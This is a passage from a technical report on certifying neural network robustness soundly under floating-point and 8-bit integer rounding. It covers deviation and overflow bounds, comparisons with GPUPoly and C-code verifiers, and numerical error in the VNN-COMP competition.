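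A float32 input cannot change by less than the gap to its neighbour. Next to 2^−24 this gap is 2^−47, so the ratio in the example is 2^24, or about 17 million. A constant therefore does exist for a finite format, but one this large would make the check useless. The jump is only about 0.0000001, so subtracting it from the margin as a fixed allowance is much better than increasing L to cover it.

### The allowance for deviation

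Murray keeps the constant of the real-valued network and separately bounds the deviation, the distance between what a floating-point layer and its real-valued counterpart output. Let x be the image and x′ any floating-point input within ε of it. Let m be the real-valued margin and m̂ the margin of the floating-point network. If E_centre limits the difference between the two at x, and E_ball limits it at every input within ε, then

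m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre.

The first line passes from floating point to real arithmetic at x′. The second moves from x′ to x, which is possible only in real arithmetic, where L is valid. The third returns to floating point. Together they give the new check:

m̂(x) > Lε + E_centre + E_ball.

In the example with L = 5 and ε = 0.3, a margin of 2 leaves 0.5 for the two error terms. Measuring the rounding error only at x would not be enough, because the input that changes the class is some other x′, where the error may be larger.

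The error bounds build up layer by layer. For a layer with n inputs, weights W and biases b, let r be the greatest possible length of its real-valued input vector and D the greatest possible deviation of that input. The greatest deviation of the output is then

D′ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖,

plus a negligible term for results extremely close to zero. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one operation, such as 2^−24, and |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The factor κ is (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, or roughly (n + 1)u when that is small. The matrix lengthens the old deviation by at most ‖W‖, and the terms with κ cover the new errors from the multiplications and additions. They use |W| because errors depend on the size of the individual products, even if the products themselves cancel.

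ReLU adds no rounding error. The first layer's input is exact, so D starts at 0, and r starts at ‖x‖ + ε. For the next layer, r becomes ‖W‖r + ‖b‖. Using these values for every layer gives bounds that hold across the whole ball.

Suppose the first layer has 784 inputs, ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 3, no biases and r = 10. In float32, κ is about 0.000047, so D′ is 0.0014. In float16, κ is 0.47 and D′ is 14, which is more than the greatest possible length of the output, so the method certifies nothing. Murray's certifier rejects any network in which nu is 1 or more at any layer, and CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs make nu 1.5 in float16.

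At the last layer, any deviation in the shared hidden values affects both scores, so part of it cancels in the margin. The bound accounts for this by multiplying D by the length of the difference between the two rows of weights. The errors from summing each score are independent, so the bound must add them.

The bound on a sum holds for any order of additions, which removes one of the two problems in the tests by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity. But it depends on the precision, so a certificate for float32 does not cover the same network in float16.

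### Excluding overflow

These error bounds fail if a number becomes too large for the format, because the result is then infinite. The certifier therefore has to show that no input in the ball causes an overflow. The largest finite value is about 3.4 × 10^38 in float32 and 65,504 in float16.

The floating-point input to a layer has a length of at most r + D. Multiplying this by the greatest length of any row of weights gives a limit S on the sum of the absolute products in any neuron. With F as the format's largest number, the layer cannot overflow if

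S(1 + γ) + the largest absolute bias < F,

again apart from a tiny term. Here γ is (1 + u)^n − 1 and allows for rounding in the sum. Murray also requires every single product to stay below F, but this follows from the first condition, since no weight is larger than the length of its row.

The overflow check uses D, and the bound on D is valid only if the earlier layers do not overflow. The certifier avoids circularity by working forwards. It checks the first layer with D = 0, computes the deviation of that layer's output, and uses that deviation to check the second layer. All the float32 networks passed this check easily.

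### What the sound check costs

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks. But verified accuracy fell on ordinary networks. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements with two classes, and EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Real-valued check | Sound check | Sound check with measurements |
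|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Photographs | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The loss is below 4 percentage points on five of the six tasks but 19 points on the photographs. The allowance for rounding averaged 1.09 times Lε on the photographs, compared with 0.08 times Lε for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. Murray attributes this difference to the length of the input vector, which is 207 times the radius for photographs and 35 times for EMNIST. The number of inputs probably contributes too, because photographs have four times as many and κ in the first layer grows with that number.

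The loss of certified inputs also depends on width. In HIGGS networks with five hidden layers, the share of inputs certified fell by 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per layer and by 5.93 points with 1,024.

A developer can recover some of the loss before deployment by also running the network in float64, as the last column shows. The distance between the float32 and float64 hidden values at x, plus the very small float64 error bound, replaces the worst-case deviation at x. This replacement works only at x, because nobody has run the network on the rest of the ball. But the float64 run also gives the actual length of each layer's output at x. Adding to this length the most that a change of ε could contribute, plus the float64 error bound, gives a smaller r for the whole ball. On photographs, the two measurements recovered more than half of the loss.

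All versions are fast. On a laptop, bounding the spectral norms took between 5.5 seconds and about three minutes per network, and each input then took 2 to 16 milliseconds. For the photograph network, bounding the norms took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours for the earlier certifier, which used exact fractions. Murray saves this time by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding error to the result.

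### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN was the only other public verifier that Murray found to be sound for floating-point execution on networks of this size. Its GPUPoly component runs DeepPoly, the linear relaxation that QEBVerif also uses, on a graphics processor. GPUPoly can certify float32 execution, but in that case it does its own calculations in float32 and widens its bounds after every operation.

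Murray therefore also tried a modified version that calculates in float64 and allows for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications, but not fully in its additions. This omission makes the version unsound for float32 and can only make its results look better. The table gives verified accuracy, including measurements for Murray's sound check.

| Task | Lipschitz: real-valued, sound | GPUPoly: real-valued, modified, original float32 |
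|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4%, 95.3% | 97.1%, 96.7%, 90.5% |
| Clothing | 79.5%, 79.1% | 49.4%, 17.5%, 0.02% |
| Photographs | 36.0%, 27.5% | 41.3%, 3.0%, 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4%, 75.0% | 74.5%, 52.1%, 0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3%, 70.1% | 54.5%, 0.7%, 0% |

As GPUPoly traces bounds back to the input, it adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances grow with the network's depth and width. The Lipschitz certifier needs only one allowance per layer. On photographs, GPUPoly verifies more than the Lipschitz certifier in real arithmetic, but far less once both allow for float32 rounding. Allowing for float64 rounding doesn't reduce how much either tool verifies, but neither certifies anything in float16.

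The comparison favours the Lipschitz method because all the networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. It also favours GPUPoly, which had an easier region to verify. GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel, and Murray chose the limit so that this region fitted inside the Euclidean ball. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image in the modified version, on a much more powerful processor than the laptop's.

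### What a proof checker has confirmed

Murray wrote the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Rocq version covers all the numbered results, including the deviation bounds, the overflow conditions, the final check and Gram iteration. The proofs assume ten standard facts about spectral norms, in addition to Rocq's own library.

Several parts are outside the checked proof:

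- The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python. It reproduced the outputs of the earlier, verified certifier on three networks, but nobody has proved that it implements the new theory correctly.
- The Rocq proof fixes one order of additions. That the same bound holds for every order is a textbook result.
- The proof assumes rounding to the nearest number and normal handling of values very close to zero. TensorFlow replaces such values with 0 in float32, so Murray ran the networks in other software and extended the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour on paper only.
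- The theory does not cover processors that combine several operations into one or use special low-precision circuits.

Generative AI helped to write both the proofs and the Python. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks them regardless of who wrote them, although a person still has to confirm that the theorems express the intended properties. Assurance that the Python is correct depends on audits and tests.

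### Verifying the C code

Another way to include rounding is to translate the network into C and give the code to a general software verifier, which models each floating-point operation exactly. Manino and colleagues built 912 test cases for this approach, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half are safe and half contain a violation. They ran eight verifiers on each case, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time.

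| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the cases, wrong on 3% and undecided on the rest. The wrong verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were all false alarms, which waste time but do not certify anything unsafe. PeSCo's ten wrong verdicts, 17% of its total, are more serious because they declared unsafe programs safe.

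The tools did best on small pieces of code. The average tool solved 42% of the cases for single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 cases with small networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and ten of those 16 used the narrowest layers, with four neurons.

Many false alarms came from mathematical functions, such as the exponential, whose code the tools did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied one library's code for these functions, almost all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected cases disappeared. This suggests that the errors came from incomplete support for C rather than an inability to model floating-point arithmetic.

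Some of the expected answers are also uncertain. The only evidence that 125 cases from an earlier competition are safe is that no counterexample is known and that verifiers using real arithmetic found them safe, a result that may not hold for the C code. Two of the 208 unsafe cases were dropped because none of their known counterexamples worked in C.

ESBMC, the most successful tool without wrong verdicts, comes from the same research group as the benchmark. The group tested it without changes, but its developers had already fixed many errors revealed by an earlier version of the benchmark. The table uses the 2024 version of ESBMC, which gave 162 correct verdicts and none wrong. The 2025 version gave 231 correct and 10 wrong, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong.

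### Numerical error in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, mostly treats networks as real-valued functions but checks counterexamples by running the networks on them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. If tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input, and the organisers ran the network on it in onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. A tool could therefore prove a property correctly in real arithmetic and still lose 150 points if another tool found an input that violates the property only because of rounding.

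Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore computed the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one. Kaulen and colleagues note that an alternative scoring, presumably the one with the small tolerance, would swap the tools in fifth and sixth place.

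Most of the leading tools claim no more than real-valued soundness. According to Murray, five of the seven ranked tools, including the top two, assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it maintains floating-point soundness.

The only quantised networks in the competition's 25 scored benchmarks were three binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, two of which also had some real-valued parameters. They were in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track.

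Wooding (2026) announced the seventh edition of VNN-COMP, to be held in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. The organisers planned to settle the rules in May, and their early announcement on the VNN-COMP website mentions neither numerical error nor quantised models. The competition's file format for properties is changing, and a post on the mailing list vnn-list announced version 2.0 in December 2025. Version 1.0 had no number types, which made it hard to distinguish a property of a real-valued network from one of a float32 network.

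### Applying the argument to 8-bit integers

Murray does not study integer networks, but much of the deviation argument would also apply to them. The three inequalities behind the check require only a Lipschitz constant for some real-valued network and a bound on how far the executed margin can be from that network's margin, whether the deviation comes from floating-point or integer arithmetic.

The integer network is best compared with a real-valued network that has the same rounded weights and biases and the same clamps. Clamping then needs no error term, because applying the same clamp, from 0 to a fixed ceiling, never increases the distance between two values. The overflow condition still applies to the 32-bit accumulator, but it is easy to meet, because a sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 26 million and the accumulator can hold 2.1 billion.

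The formula for the deviation becomes simpler. Integer sums are exact, so all the terms with κ vanish. Each of the layer's k neurons then rounds its result by at most half a step s. If the rescaling is otherwise exact, the greatest deviation is

D′ = ‖W‖D + (s/2)√k.

The new error does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the values. With a step of 1/16 and 128 neurons, it is 0.35, about 250 times the float32 error of 0.0014 in the earlier example. It is still much smaller than the float16 error of 14, because the float16 bound assumes every addition rounds to 11 bits.

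Even so, a deviation of 0.35 per layer is large. Suppose a network has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, as Murray's digit network does, and that every spectral norm is 1. The deviation reaches 2.8 after the last hidden layer. If the difference between the two rows of output weights also has length 1, then L is 1. At radius 0.3, the real-valued check requires a margin above 0.3, while the sound check would require more than 0.3 + 2.8 + 2.8, or about 6, even without counting the rounding of the output scores.

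A developer can compute the real-valued margin m(x) directly at high precision and use it in place of m̂(x), which removes E_centre and reduces the requirement to about 3.1. Also using a step of 1/128 would reduce it to about 0.65, although 8-bit activations above 2 would be clamped. Even then, the allowance for rounding would be slightly larger than the allowance for changes to the image. Each further layer adds another rounding error and multiplies the earlier ones by its spectral norm, so the method is most likely to give useful certificates for shallow networks.
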